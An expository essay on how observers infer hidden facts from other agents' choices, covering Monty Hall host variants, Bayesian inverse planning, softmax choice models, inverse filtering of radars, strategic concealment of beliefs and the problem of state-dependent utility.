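# Inferring facts about the world from what other agents do

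## How an action becomes evidence

People learn about things they cannot see by watching what others do. A pedestrian who sees the neighbours leave home with umbrellas expects rain, and a general guesses at an enemy's plan from the way its troops move. The tools for such inferences come from decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose under uncertainty, and game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what other agents choose. The actor is the agent who acts, and the observer is the agent who sees the action and updates beliefs on it. The state is the fact about the world that the observer wants to know and cannot see.

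An action differs from a thermometer reading because someone chose it. How much an observer can learn from it depends on how the actor chose, which the observer usually has to guess.

### Bayes' rule for actions

The basic rule for learning from evidence is Bayes' rule, and its simplest form uses odds. Take two rival hypotheses about the state, A and B. The observer gives each a probability before seeing the action (the prior) and another afterwards (the posterior). With the upright bar read as "given", the rule is:

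P(A | action) / P(B | action) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(action | A) / P(action | B)]

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the action if A is true divided by its probability if B is true. *Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl* (Rosenthal, 2005) gives an example. Either Alice or Betty is in the shower, with equal probability, and whoever it is starts to sing. Alice always sings in the shower, and Betty sings a quarter of the time. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the odds that it is Alice go from 1:1 to 4:1, and the probability rises to 4/5. If Betty always sang too, the ratio would be 1 and the singing would not be evidence of who was in the shower.

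The likelihoods for an action come from the actor's strategy, whereas those for a barometer reading come from physics or past records. A strategy is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each thing the actor might know. If the actor knows the state, P(action | A) is the probability the strategy gives that action when A is true. The observer therefore needs to know the strategy, but a single action doesn't show what the actor would have done in other circumstances.

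### One open door, four hosts

The Monty Hall puzzle shows how much an inference from an action can depend on the part of the agent's strategy that we don't see. A car is behind one of three doors, and a goat is behind each of the other two. The contestant points to door 1. The host opens door 3, shows her a goat, and asks whether she would like to switch to door 2. Marilyn vos Savant printed the puzzle in her *Parade* magazine column in 1990 and advised switching. *Behind Monty Hall's Doors* (Tierney, 1991) reports her estimate that she received 10,000 letters in response, most of them disagreeing and close to 1,000 of them from people with doctorates. The usual objection was that two closed doors remain, so each must have an even chance of hiding the car.

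The objectors were wrong under the rules vos Savant had in mind, but her column didn't state those rules, and the answer changes under others. Suppose the car is equally likely to be behind each door at the start, and consider four hosts.

The rule-bound host must open one of the two doors the contestant did not pick, show a goat, and offer the switch. If both doors hide goats, he tosses a coin to choose between them. So when the contestant has picked door 1 and the car is there, the host opens door 3 half the time. If the car is behind door 2, he always opens door 3.

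The random host picks blindly between doors 2 and 3 and happens to show a goat, but he could have exposed the car. In Rosenthal's version, he slips on a banana peel and falls against the door.

The lazy host comes from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (Fallis and Lewis, 2026). He follows all the rules, but the latch on door 2 is stiff, so he opens door 3 whenever he has a choice.

The mean host offers a switch only when the first pick was right. Otherwise he opens no door and makes no offer.

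| Host | Chance of what she saw if the car is behind door 1 | Same, if behind door 2 | Likelihood ratio, door 2 to door 1 | Switching wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-bound | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Lazy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Mean (coin toss between 2 and 3) | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | never |

The contestant sees the same thing in every row. With the lazy host, the chance that switching wins also depends on which door he opens. If he struggles with the latch and opens door 2, the car must be behind door 3, so switching is certain to win. Rosenthal gives one formula for the cases in between. If a host who must show a goat opens door 3 with probability p when he has a choice, switching after he opens it wins with probability 1/(1 + p). That probability is 2/3 if he chooses by coin toss (p = 1/2) and 1/2 if he always opens door 3 when he can (p = 1).

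A contestant who does not know which host she faces can assign a probability to each. Suppose she thinks the rule-bound and the mean host are equally likely. If the car is behind door 1, both hosts open door 3 and make the offer half the time, so the chance of what she saw is 1/2. If the car is behind door 2, only the rule-bound host makes the offer, so the chance is again 1/2. The car is therefore equally likely to be behind either door. Switching improves her chances only if she initially gave the rule-bound host a probability of more than half.

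Gill, in *The Monty Hall Problem is not a Probability Puzzle* (2010), doubts that subjective probabilities are the right way to represent ignorance of the host's choices, and prefers game theory. A contestant who picks her first door at random and always switches wins two times in three, whichever goat door the host tends to open, so she doesn't need to assign probabilities to his choices. This guarantee requires a host who always opens a goat door and always offers the switch, so it fails against a mean host who offers the switch only when her first door hides the car.

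### Why the popular shortcuts fail

In effect, the objectors cross out door 3 and leave the other two as they were. *Updating Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2003) shows that crossing out is legitimate only if the observation was equally probable in every state that remains. The random host meets that condition, but a host who must show a goat cannot meet it for both of the doors he might open. If he always opens door 3 when he can, crossing out gives the right answer after he opens door 3 and a badly wrong one after he opens door 2. This is because seeing a fact differs from the fact's being true. *Monty Hall drives a wedge between Judy Benjamin and the Sleeping Beauty*, a reply to the philosopher Luc Bovens, explains the difference in terms of messages. Someone who learns a proposition also learns that this message arrived rather than any of the others that might have.

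Many people who defend switching reason no better. Fallis and Lewis take three common arguments for switching from textbooks, popular books and teaching videos, and show that each fails when the set-up changes slightly.

The contestant can learn something about door 1 even though the host could not have opened it. The random host could not open door 1 either, yet with him its probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2. So the restriction alone cannot explain, as one argument claims, why door 1 stays at 1/3 and door 2 rises to 2/3 in the standard game. Fallis and Lewis give an everyday parallel. Your keys are in your pockets, your backpack or the car, and you are too tired to walk to the car. When your pockets turn out to be empty, the car becomes more likely, even though you could not have searched it.

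A stronger version of the argument is that the contestant knew all along that the host would show her a goat, so seeing one cannot change the probability that the car is behind door 1. The random host is not a counterexample to this version, but the lazy host is. The contestant knew that he would open a door, but not which one, and a lazy host's choice of door is informative.

The remaining argument is that switching wins whenever sticking would have lost, which happens two times in three. This is sound advice for someone who must decide before any door opens. Always switching also wins 2/3 of all games against the lazy host, but that figure averages the games in which he opens door 2, where switching always wins, with those in which he opens door 3, where it wins half the time. It therefore doesn't give the chance of winning once a particular door has been opened. Computer simulations that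 pool all the games have the same defect.

All three arguments fail when the priors are unequal. Suppose the car is behind doors 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/3, 2/15 and 8/15, and the rule-bound host opens door 3. The prior odds of door 1 against door 2 are 5:2 and the likelihood ratio is 1:2, so the posterior odds are 5:4 and she should stick with door 1.

Fallis and Lewis allow that these arguments may only be abbreviated, with the host's rules taken for granted, but they think too much is missing, since filling it in generally means doing the Bayesian calculation anyway. They give a valid repair of the counting argument, but only for symmetrical cases. If doors 2 and 3 start out equally likely to hide the car and the host treats them alike, the best decision cannot depend on which one he opens, and the best advance plan is still best afterwards. In general, they advise asking how probable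 the evidence is under each hypothesis. The likelihood ratio compares these probabilities, and this method works for every host in the table.

People find this hard even when they know the probabilities. In *Likelihood neglect bias and the mental simulations approach*, Wilcox (2024) gave the standard Monty Hall puzzle to 50 people who had never seen it. Forty correctly said that the host was 50 percent likely to open the door he did if the car was behind the player's door, and 100 percent likely if it was behind the other closed door, but still judged the car equally likely to be behind either. None of the 50 answered the puzzle correctly. Another 50 people first learned to imagine a batch of games, such as 30 with the car behind each door in ten. The host opens the door in question in five of the ten games where the car is behind the player's door, and in all ten where it is behind the other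 closed door. The car is therefore behind the other closed door in ten of those 15 games. Sixteen people in this group answered correctly.

Wilcox then changed the puzzle so that the host, when he had a choice, opened the door in question only 10 percent of the time. In this version, switching wins with probability 10/11. Nine of 25 people who had seen the batch-of-games explanation for the standard puzzle chose the right answer, compared with one of 25 in each of two groups who had seen popular explanations. Nearly half of the people in those two groups carried over the old answer of 2/3. The groups were small and the experiments used only three-door puzzles, so they are better evidence about these explanations than about human reasoning in general.

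### How an action differs from a natural trace

*The Monty Hall Dilemma Revisited* (Mueser and Granberg, 1999) contrasts the Monty Hall host with a source that has no stake in the outcome. A traveller at a three-way fork picks road 1. A philosopher writes each road's destination on a slip of paper, and the traveller draws one slip at random. It shows that road 3 goes to the wrong place. Roads 1 and 2 are still equally likely to be right, because nobody chose which slip would turn up. Footprints and barometer readings are like the slip in this respect, but actions differ from it in three ways.

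The state of the world affects what an agent does through the agent's beliefs and aims. A neighbour carries an umbrella because she believes rain is coming and wants to stay dry. If she misread the forecast, anyone who takes the umbrella as a sign of rain will be wrong too. An observer therefore has to reason about the actor and the state of the world together. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) models an observer who does this while searching for an amulet held by one of several wizards. The observer assigns probabilities to what another searcher wants and believes, so it never needs to know the other's goal for certain. It updates these probabilities after each move and keeps watching only while it expects to save more in its own search than it loses by waiting.

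An actor may also choose an action for its effect on the observer. Tierney played the game at the dining table of Monty Hall, the real host of the show behind the puzzle. In one round, Tierney had picked the right door, and Hall offered him cash not to switch, raising the bid from $3,000 to $5,000. As the bids rose, Tierney became surer that the car was behind the other door, as Hall intended. He switched and got a goat. The statistician Persi Diaconis told Tierney that, strictly, nobody can answer the puzzle as printed without knowing the host's motivation. Someone who reports only the convenient facts also takes advantage of observers who don't know their motivation. Observers can look for actions that are hard to stage, and the political scientist Robert Jervis drew a similar distinction in 1970. *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* recounts that he separated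 signals of an actor's intentions, which are easy to send, from indices, which demand too much of the actor or are too much a part of the actor to fake.

Some people do consider motive when it matters. Mueser and Granberg gave 328 students versions of the Monty Hall puzzle. When the wording let the host act as he liked, 30 percent switched doors if he wanted to help them and 11 percent if he wanted them to lose. When the wording fixed what the host would do, his wishes made no substantial difference, which is correct because they could not affect his actions. However, the choices were hypothetical, and most students kept their first door in every version.

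Finally, an agent may change its actions when observers change how they interpret them. Clouds remain as good a sign of rain however many people learn to read them, but Hall changed what he did. For twenty rounds he followed the standard rules, and Tierney won four cars in ten by sticking and eight in ten by switching. Hall then reread the column, noticed that it didn't require him to offer a switch, and for the last ten rounds offered one only when Tierney's first pick was right. Tierney, by then convinced that he should switch, lost all ten. Mueser and Granberg explain that once a contestant is known to switch, a host who is free to choose and wants to keep the car should offer a switch only when switching loses. *Norbert Wiener's Animal/Machine* quotes the mathematician's theological version of this contrast. The scientist's adversary might be an Augustinian devil, which is merely the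 absence of order, or a Manichaean devil, who plays poker against us and readily bluffs.

### Types, strategies and equilibrium

When each side's best choice depends on the other's, the observer cannot determine the actor's strategy from past frequencies alone. Game theorists look for strategies and beliefs that are consistent with each other. A small invented example shows how this works.

A forager who knows the local woods sets out for mushrooms, and a newcomer watches which path she takes. There are two woods, one to the north and one to the south. One holds 10 kilos of mushrooms and the other holds 4, and the newcomer thinks each is equally likely to be the richer one. Anyone alone in a wood takes everything in it, and two people in the same wood share equally.

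The state is which wood is rich. Private information is what the actor knows about the state, or about herself, that the observer does not; here the forager knows the state itself. A type is one of the possible versions of an actor, defined by its private information or preferences, so there are two types of forager, one who knows that north is rich and one who knows that south is. Her strategy gives the path each type takes, and the newcomer's gives his response to each path. An equilibrium is a set of strategies and beliefs in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone and beliefs follow from the strategies wherever Bayes' rule applies. (The rule is silent about an action that no type ever takes, because it would then divide zero by zero.)

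Suppose both types head for the rich wood and the newcomer follows. When he sees her go north, he is certain that north is rich. He gets 5 kilos by following and would get 4 in the other wood. She also gets 5, and would get 2 if she went to the poor wood and he followed her there. Neither gains by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium. Her path reveals which wood is rich, even though she would much rather he didn't follow.

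Types can also differ in what they want. Suppose 60 percent of the people who come down the lane are foragers and the rest are walking dogs, and dog walkers are equally likely to take either path. To find the likelihood, the newcomer averages over the types. If north is rich, the chance that the next person goes north is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If south is rich, it is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The likelihood ratio is 4, so after seeing someone go north, he can be only 80 percent sure that north is rich.

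Now suppose again that everyone is a forager, but that each wants to keep the rich wood secret, so that being followed there leaves her with the equivalent of 1 kilo instead of 5. If a newcomer will follow her, she does better in the poor wood, where she still gets 2. Heading straight for the rich wood is therefore no longer part of an equilibrium in which the newcomer follows. If he still interprets her path as he did before, he follows her to the poor wood and shares 4 kilos.

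## Reading choices made without an audience in mind

Actions are easiest to interpret when the actor pursues her own ends and ignores anyone who may be watching. The newcomer in the lane can then ask what someone would have to want and believe to take that path, without wondering what the forager wants him to think. This is called inverse planning. Planning goes from aims and beliefs to an action, so the observer works backward from the action to the aims and beliefs, then uses the beliefs to infer the state of the world.

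To infer facts about the world from an actor's choices, an observer needs a model of how beliefs and aims produce behaviour, and has to assume that the actor is at least roughly rational. Different situations require different models, and *AutoToM* (2025) describes a program that proposes a model for each question and adjusts it as needed.

### From the rain to the umbrella and back

Suppose you work in a room without windows, and a colleague walks past on her way out, carrying an umbrella. The weather affects what she sees, which changes what she believes, and she acts on that belief and on her wish to stay dry without carrying an umbrella for nothing. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, give each step a probability and reverse the chain with Bayes' rule:

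P(state, percept, beliefs, desires | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | state) × P(old belief, desires, state)

The percept is what the actor sees, and the sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer calculates the right-hand side for every combination of state, percept, beliefs and desires, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. To find the probability of rain, the observer adds up the probabilities of all the combinations in which it is raining.

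Suppose you put the chance of rain at 0.3 before you see her. She takes the umbrella with probability 0.95 if she thinks it is raining and 0.10 if she doesn't. If she has looked outside, she knows whether it is raining. The chance that it is raining and she takes the umbrella is 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285, and the chance that it is dry and she takes it anyway is 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.07. Given that she takes the umbrella, the probability of rain is therefore 0.285/0.355, or about 0.80.

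Now suppose that she hasn't looked outside and relies on a forecast that is right 80 percent of the time. On a wet day she takes the umbrella with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78. On a dry day the forecast is wrong 20 percent of the time, so the probability is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.27. The likelihood ratio drops from 9.5 to 2.9, and if she takes the umbrella, the probability of rain is only about 0.55. She responds to her beliefs exactly as before, but her beliefs are less accurate. If you had heard the forecast of rain yourself, you would have put the chance of rain at 0.63. Seeing her take the umbrella can't raise your estimate above that, because everything she knows about the weather comes from the forecast.

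If you don't know whether she looked outside or relied on the forecast, and think the two equally likely, you average the likelihoods, which gives 0.865 on a wet day and 0.185 on a dry one. The probability of rain is then about 0.67.

An observer who already knows the state can use the same calculation to infer desires and mistaken beliefs. In one of Baker and colleagues' scenarios, a student leaves his office to look for lunch. There are three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, but the campus has only two parking spots. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but he walks past it and around a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one. The 16 people who judged this scene thought that he wanted Mexican food most and Lebanese least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building.

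The Mexican truck isn't on campus that day, so a rule such as "people want what they walk towards" could never have produced this answer. The detour makes sense if he hoped to find something he liked better than Korean food, and turning back shows that he didn't prefer the Lebanese truck. The building helps to separate what he believed from what he wanted. Choices alone cannot do this in general, as the next section explains.

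### How reliably the actor chooses

People don't always do what serves them best, and an observer who assumes that they do will be too confident. The usual remedy is the softmax rule, which makes better actions more likely without making them certain:

P(action) = exp(β × expected utility of the action) / sum of exp(β × expected utility) over all available actions

The expected utility of an action is the average value of its possible results, weighted by how likely the actor thinks each one is. β measures how reliably the actor picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing the best action. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses the same rule with costs instead of utilities, so its exponent has a minus sign.

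When there are only two actions, the odds of choosing one over the other are exp(β × the difference in expected utility). With β = 1, the colleague's probabilities of 0.95 and 0.10 fit this rule if taking the umbrella is worth 2.94 units more than leaving it when she thinks it is raining, and 2.20 units less when she thinks it is dry. The table keeps those values fixed and varies β for a colleague who has looked outside.

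| β | Chance she takes the umbrella if it is raining | Same, if it is dry | Likelihood ratio | Probability of rain after seeing the umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 3.3 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 9.5 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.997 | 0.012 | 82 | 0.97 |

A lower β weakens the inference because a careless actor is nearly as likely to take a given action whatever the weather. Since β multiplies the utilities, doubling it has the same effect as doubling everything the actor stands to gain or lose. The rule therefore implies that we can learn more from a person's choices when a mistake would be worse for her.

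The exception is when the same action is best in every state. Suppose the umbrella also keeps off the sun, so that taking it is worth 3 units more than going without when it rains and 1 unit more when it is dry. At β = 1 she takes it with probability 0.95 in the rain and 0.73 when it is dry, so seeing her take it is weak evidence of rain. As β grows, both probabilities approach 1 and the evidence disappears, so an observer would learn nothing from seeing a perfectly rational actor carry the umbrella.

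### Working out the likelihoods from the actor's decision

An observer who hasn't watched the colleague on many earlier days needs another source for numbers like 0.95 and 0.10. An expert could estimate how likely the actor is to take each action in each circumstance. Milch and Koller (2000), in *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions*, propose calculating these probabilities by solving the actor's decision problem.

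The method represents the problem as an influence diagram, a network with three kinds of node. Chance nodes stand for uncertain facts, decision nodes for the actor's choices, and utility nodes for what the actor cares about. The arrows into a decision node show what the actor knows when making that choice. An algorithm starts with the last decision, finds the best action for each set of facts the actor might know by then, and works backwards to the first decision. The observer then replaces each decision node with a chance node that gives the best action a probability of 1. The result is a Bayesian network, a standard tool for calculating how evidence about one variable changes the probabilities of the others.

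In their hypothetical crisis, Iraq is considering whether to buy anthrax and develop a missile that could carry it to American air bases. The United States is vaccinating its troops, but for ethical reasons it has never run controlled studies of the vaccine, whereas Iraq may have. Iraq would have to develop the missile in an old weapons plant that is prone to fire, and American satellites would see a fire there.

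The United States starts out 80 percent sure that the vaccine works. In the model, it is rational for Iraq to buy anthrax only if it has seen that the vaccine does not work, and to develop the missile only if it has bought anthrax. If the satellites see a fire, Iraq is probably developing the missile. The American probability that the vaccine works therefore falls below 0.8 if there is a fire, and stays at 0.8 or above if there is not. The fire is evidence about the vaccine only because Iraq's decisions connect the two.

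Every step in this argument depends on what the observer assumes about the actor, and Milch and Koller show how to relax some of those assumptions. If the United States doesn't know whether Iraq tested the vaccine, an extra node can represent that uncertainty. Another can represent uncertainty about Iraq's preferences, such as how much it dislikes doing business with criminal arms dealers.

The inference assumes a common prior, meaning that everyone starts with the same probabilities and disagrees only because of what they have since observed. If Iraq had been more sceptical of the vaccine from the start, its purchase would reveal that scepticism rather than the result of a test. The inference also assumes that the actor always chooses the best action. If Iraq chose by a softmax rule instead, which sometimes selects worse actions, it might have bought the anthrax by mistake, and the fire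 would be weaker evidence.

The method handles any number of agents with beliefs, but only one who makes decisions. With several decision-makers, the best choice for each depends on what the others do, and Milch and Koller acknowledge that game theory then doesn't define a unique answer. Suppose Ann and Ben are walking to lunch together, both know the weather, and one umbrella covers them both. When it rains, there are two equilibria, one in which only Ann brings an umbrella and one in which only Ben does. You see only Ben, who has no umbrella. You can infer that it is dry if Ben is the one who brings the umbrella when it rains, but you can't infer anything about the weather if Ann is. Both equilibria are rational, so assuming that Ann and Ben are rational isn't enough to determine how likely Ben is to have no umbrella when it rains.

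### Whether people reason this way

Baker and colleagues tested whether people's guesses about the world follow the same logic. In their second experiment, 176 people looked at maps showing the path of someone searching for lunch. There were food carts in the north, west and east spots, one Afghani, one Burmese and one Colombian, but the map didn't show which was where. Participants knew that the walker liked Afghani food best and Colombian least, and that he would search until he found the best cart that was open. The Afghani and Burmese carts could each be open or closed, which gave four combinations. With six ways to place the carts, there were 24 possible worlds.

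In one scenario the walker can see the north spot from the start. He goes on until he can see the west spot, then returns to the north and eats there. He would not have gone on if the north cart had been an open Afghani one, and he would not have come back to a Colombian one without checking the east spot. So the north cart is Burmese. He would also have checked the east spot if the Afghani cart could still have been there, so the Afghani cart must be in the west, and closed. The participants overwhelmingly chose this arrangement.

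Other paths are less informative. If he goes straight to the north cart, it is probably the Afghani one, but his path doesn't show which of the other two carts is where. If he looks north and then eats in the west, the Afghani cart is probably in the west, though it might be in the north and closed, with the Burmese cart in the west. People's answers and the model's were both less certain in such cases.

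Participants rated the probability of each of the six arrangements of the carts in 19 scenarios. The researchers compared the average ratings with the predictions of their full model and of three simpler ones. They fitted each model to some of the scenarios and tested it on the rest, repeating this for 100,000 random splits. The table gives the median correlation for each model and the range that covers 95 percent of the splits.

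| Model | How it explains the path | Correlation with people's judgements | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | The walker sees part of the scene, updates his beliefs and avoids needless walking | 0.91 | 0.86 to 0.94 |
| True beliefs | The walker already knows where everything is | 0.63 | 0.24 to 0.83 |
| No cost | Walking costs him nothing | 0.46 | 0.17 to 0.79 |
| Motion cues | No beliefs or desires, only movement towards each spot | 0.61 | 0.10 to 0.83 |

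The ranges for the three simpler models overlap so much that their order means little, but all three lie entirely below the range for the full model. The motion-cue model's failure is notable because it had 48 adjustable weights, and because the question was about carts, not about what the walker was thinking. Participants seem to have reasoned about his mind to learn about the world.

The evidence for motion cues was more mixed in an earlier experiment with the food trucks, where people rated the student's beliefs and desires. The motion-cue model predicted belief ratings about as well as the full model (correlations of 0.77 versus 0.78), but it predicted desire ratings less well (0.62 versus 0.91).

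A high correlation also doesn't show that people carry out these calculations in their heads. Baker and colleagues say that their theory concerns what people compute, not the steps by which they do it. The participants had learned the walker's preferences and search rule in advance, and he never made a pointless detour. The experiment therefore shows that people can work backward from someone's actions when they know his strategy, but not how well they guess a stranger's strategy or whether their conclusions about real people are correct.

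A study of sports photographs comes closer to measuring accuracy. In *Spot The Ball*, Balamurugan, Wu and colleagues (2025) digitally removed the ball from 150 images of football, basketball and volleyball matches. They laid a grid of 60 cells over each image and asked 150 people, 50 for each sport, where the ball had been. The ball covered slightly more than two cells on average, so a random guess would be right about 4 percent of the time. Participants were right between 19 and 34 percent of the time, depending on the sport. They did best at basketball, where the players fill more of the picture and it is easier to see which way they are facing, and worst at football.

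Players watch the ball because they need to play it, so their eyes and bodies point towards it whether or not anyone is looking at them. When participants explained in writing how they had guessed the ball's location, they mentioned gaze and posture about equally. But some of their success may have come from knowing where balls usually are. They guessed the centre of the image too often and placed the ball near a player in 65 to 75 percent of their guesses, although only 52 percent of the balls were near one. The study didn't include images with the players' gaze obscured, which would have shown how much gaze contributed.

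Balamurugan and colleagues also tested four AI models that were small or already dated by late 2025. None was right more than 17 percent of the time. The models placed the ball near a player in about 90 percent of their guesses, and telling them to consider gaze and posture didn't reliably help.

### Recovering a tracker's beliefs from its moves

Engineers apply inverse planning to machines that track moving objects. After each noisy measurement of an aircraft, a radar uses a procedure called a filter to update its belief, which is a set of probabilities for where the aircraft is. Inverse filtering works backwards from the belief to the measurements and the quality of the sensor. According to *Inverse Stochastic Filtering for Inverse Cognition in Counter-adversarial systems* (2026), earlier inverse filters served purposes such as detecting faults and sharpening blurred images, while defence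 against hostile systems has motivated the recent work. The defender first checks whether the hostile radar's behaviour is consistent with maximising some utility. If it is, the defender uses an inverse filter to estimate the radar's belief and prepare for its next action.

In this setting the aircraft is the observer and the radar is the actor. The aircraft knows its own position, and what it can't see is the radar's belief and how accurate the radar's sensor is. Mattila, Rojas and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Filtering for Hidden Markov Models with Applications to Counter-Adversarial Autonomous Systems*, study the case in which there are finitely many positions and finitely many possible measurements. The aircraft moves between positions at random, with probabilities that depend only on where it is now. After each measurement, the radar updates its belief as follows:

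new P(position i) ∝ P(measurement | position i) × sum over all positions j of [P(move from j to i) × old P(position j)]

The aircraft cannot see this belief, so it must infer it from the radar's actions. Mattila and colleagues assume that the radar chooses the action with the lowest expected loss, and that the aircraft knows the loss function. For example, suppose the aircraft is at either kilometre 0 or kilometre 10 of a road, and the radar's loss is the square of the distance between the aircraft and the point it aims at. The radar then does best by aiming at the average of the two positions, weighted by its probabilities. If it aims at kilometre 7, the aircraft can infer that the radar gives kilometre 10 a probability of 0.7.

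They prove that the belief can always be recovered uniquely in this way if the cost is a smooth, bowl-shaped function of the action, the action is unrestricted, and the costs for different positions differ enough in how they change with the action. In the road example, recovery would fail if the aircraft could also be at kilometre 5, because an aim at kilometre 5 might mean that the radar is certain of that position or that it is evenly split between the two ends. It would also fail if the antenna couldn't turn past kilometre 6, because an aim at kilometre 6 would then show only that the probability of kilometre 10 is at least 0.6. If the radar's actions don't depend on its belief, nothing about its sensor can be inferred from them.

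Once the aircraft has a series of the radar's beliefs, it can look for the model that produced them. The first uniqueness result requires every move between positions and every measurement to have a positive probability. It also requires the tables of these probabilities to have full column rank, which rules out, for instance, a position whose pattern of measurements is a blend of the patterns for other positions. If two radars meet these conditions and update every belief in the same way, they must have the same model of the aircraft's movements and the same model of their sensor.

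Nobody can watch a radar update every possible belief, but the main result of Mattila and colleagues is that, if there are X positions, seeing X + 1 suitable beliefs updated after each kind of measurement is enough. The first X beliefs must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, and the last must be a weighted sum of all the first X with no zero weights.

The result identifies the radar's model of its sensor. Even if that model is wrong, the aircraft can use it to estimate how the sensor really behaves. The aircraft first works out which measurement must have turned each of the radar's beliefs into the next. It also knows where it really was each time, so it can then count how often each position led to each measurement. The estimate improves with every action the radar takes. If the radar doesn't recalibrate, the estimate will eventually be more accurate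 than the radar's own model.

In simulations with five positions and three possible measurements, about 50 successive beliefs were usually enough to recover the model, compared with a rough theoretical estimate of 375. Recovery also succeeded when some moves were impossible, so the method doesn't strictly require positive probabilities. However, the algorithm received exact beliefs in these tests, which an aircraft that misjudged the radar's costs would not have.

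### When the tracker knows it is watched

Inferring the radar's beliefs from its actions depends on the radar choosing the best action for what it believes. Lourenço, Mattila and colleagues (2020), in *How to Protect Your Privacy?*, show how an actor can defeat this inference by choosing a slightly worse action. The actor decides how much worse than the best action it will accept, such as 10 percent, and then looks for the action within that limit that would mislead the observer most.

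In the road example, a radar that gives kilometre 10 a probability of 0.7 has an expected loss of 21 if it aims at kilometre 7. Aiming elsewhere adds the square of the distance from kilometre 7. If the radar accepts up to 10 percent more loss, it can aim anywhere between about kilometre 5.55 and kilometre 8.45, and an observer who assumes the aim minimises expected loss will infer a probability anywhere from 0.555 to 0.845. Small deceptions add especially little loss. Aiming at kilometre 6.5 shifts the inferred probability by 0.05 and raises the loss by about 1 percent, because the loss curve is flat near its lowest point, while the inferred probability changes in proportion to the aim.

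An observer who tries to infer an actor's belief from its action may recover a wrong belief, several possible beliefs or none. If no belief could justify the action, the actor's belief stays private, but the observer may realize that the actor is hiding something. Lourenço and colleagues simulated an investor whose rival tries to infer the investor's view of the market from the stocks it holds. When the investor always chose the best portfolio, the rival could recover its view every time. Small changes to the portfolio hid the view, and larger budgets hid it better until further increases made no difference.

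An actor can conceal its aims in a similar way. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) describes a radar that adjusts its responses until they only just pass a test for utility maximisation. This makes it hard for an adversary to infer the radar's aims, and the radar loses little performance.

These schemes work against an observer who keeps assuming that each action is the actor's best, but one who suspected concealment would interpret the actions differently. The later section on how measuring behaviour changes it covers this problem, which Lourenço and colleagues partly address. Because an adversary could uncover a fixed rule for distorting actions, they also consider an investor who picks a portfolio at random, using calculated probabilities. In their simulations, this investor hid its beliefs better on average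 than one who followed a fixed rule, but at a higher cost.

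## What choices cannot reveal: beliefs, wants and mistakes

An actor's behaviour can leave an observer uncertain even when the actor isn't trying to hide anything. Suppose a newcomer to a riverside street wants to know how likely the houses are to flood. The household next door has read a reliable survey of the river, and the newcomer learns that this household would pay up to 200 a year for flood insurance.

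The most a household will pay for flood insurance depends on how likely it thinks a flood is and how much it would mind one. Assume that premiums and harm are measured in the same units and that insurance removes the harm entirely. A pessimistic household gives a flood a probability of 0.02 and would mind it as much as losing 10,000, so it will pay up to 0.02 × 10,000 = 200. An attached household gives a flood a probability of only 0.01 but loves its home and would mind twice as much, so it will also pay up to 0.01 × 20,000 = 200.

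Watching for longer doesn't help tell the two kinds of household apart, because only the product of probability and utility affects their choices. Both kinds buy at every premium below 200, refuse at every premium above it, and would pay up to 100 for a policy that covers half the harm.

Suppose the newcomer knows that the true risk is either 0.01 or 0.02, and that how much people mind floods does not depend on the risk. The likelihood ratio for 0.02 against 0.01 is then the share of households that would put the harm of a flood at 10,000, divided by the share that would put it at 20,000. If the two shares are equal, the ratio is 1 and he learns nothing about the river.

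### Any probabilities will fit

The flood case illustrates a general problem. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage set out conditions under which a person's choices are consistent with maximising expected utility, and showed that the choices then seem to determine a single set of probabilities. But the probabilities are unique only if the same payoff has the same utility in every state, as Baccelli explains in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (2019). Utility that varies between states is called state-dependent, and Savage's conditions exclude only some forms of it.

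Suppose that probabilities p and a utility function u fit all of an actor's choices. Take any other probabilities q that give every state some chance, and rescale the utility of each payoff x in each state s:

utility of x in state s = [p(s) / q(s)] × u(x)

The observer calculates expected utility by multiplying this utility by q(s), which cancels and leaves p(s) × u(x) as before. Every option keeps its expected utility, so the actor makes the same choices. If p gives a flood a probability of 0.02, an observer could just as well claim that the household thinks a flood has a probability of 0.5, if he divides all utilities in a flood by 25 and multiplies all utilities without a flood by 1.96.

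Even if we assume that an agent's utilities don't vary with the state, the probabilities we infer from her choices depend on what we count as the payoff. Baccelli takes an example from Schervish and colleagues. Suppose a trader is indifferent between winning a pound if some event happens and winning a pound if it doesn't. If she values a pound the same either way, she gives the event a probability of 1/2. But suppose a pound will buy one dollar if the event happens and half a dollar if it doesn't. If she instead values a dollar the same either way, the same indifference means she gives the event a probability of 1/3, because 1/3 × 1 = 2/3 × 1/2.

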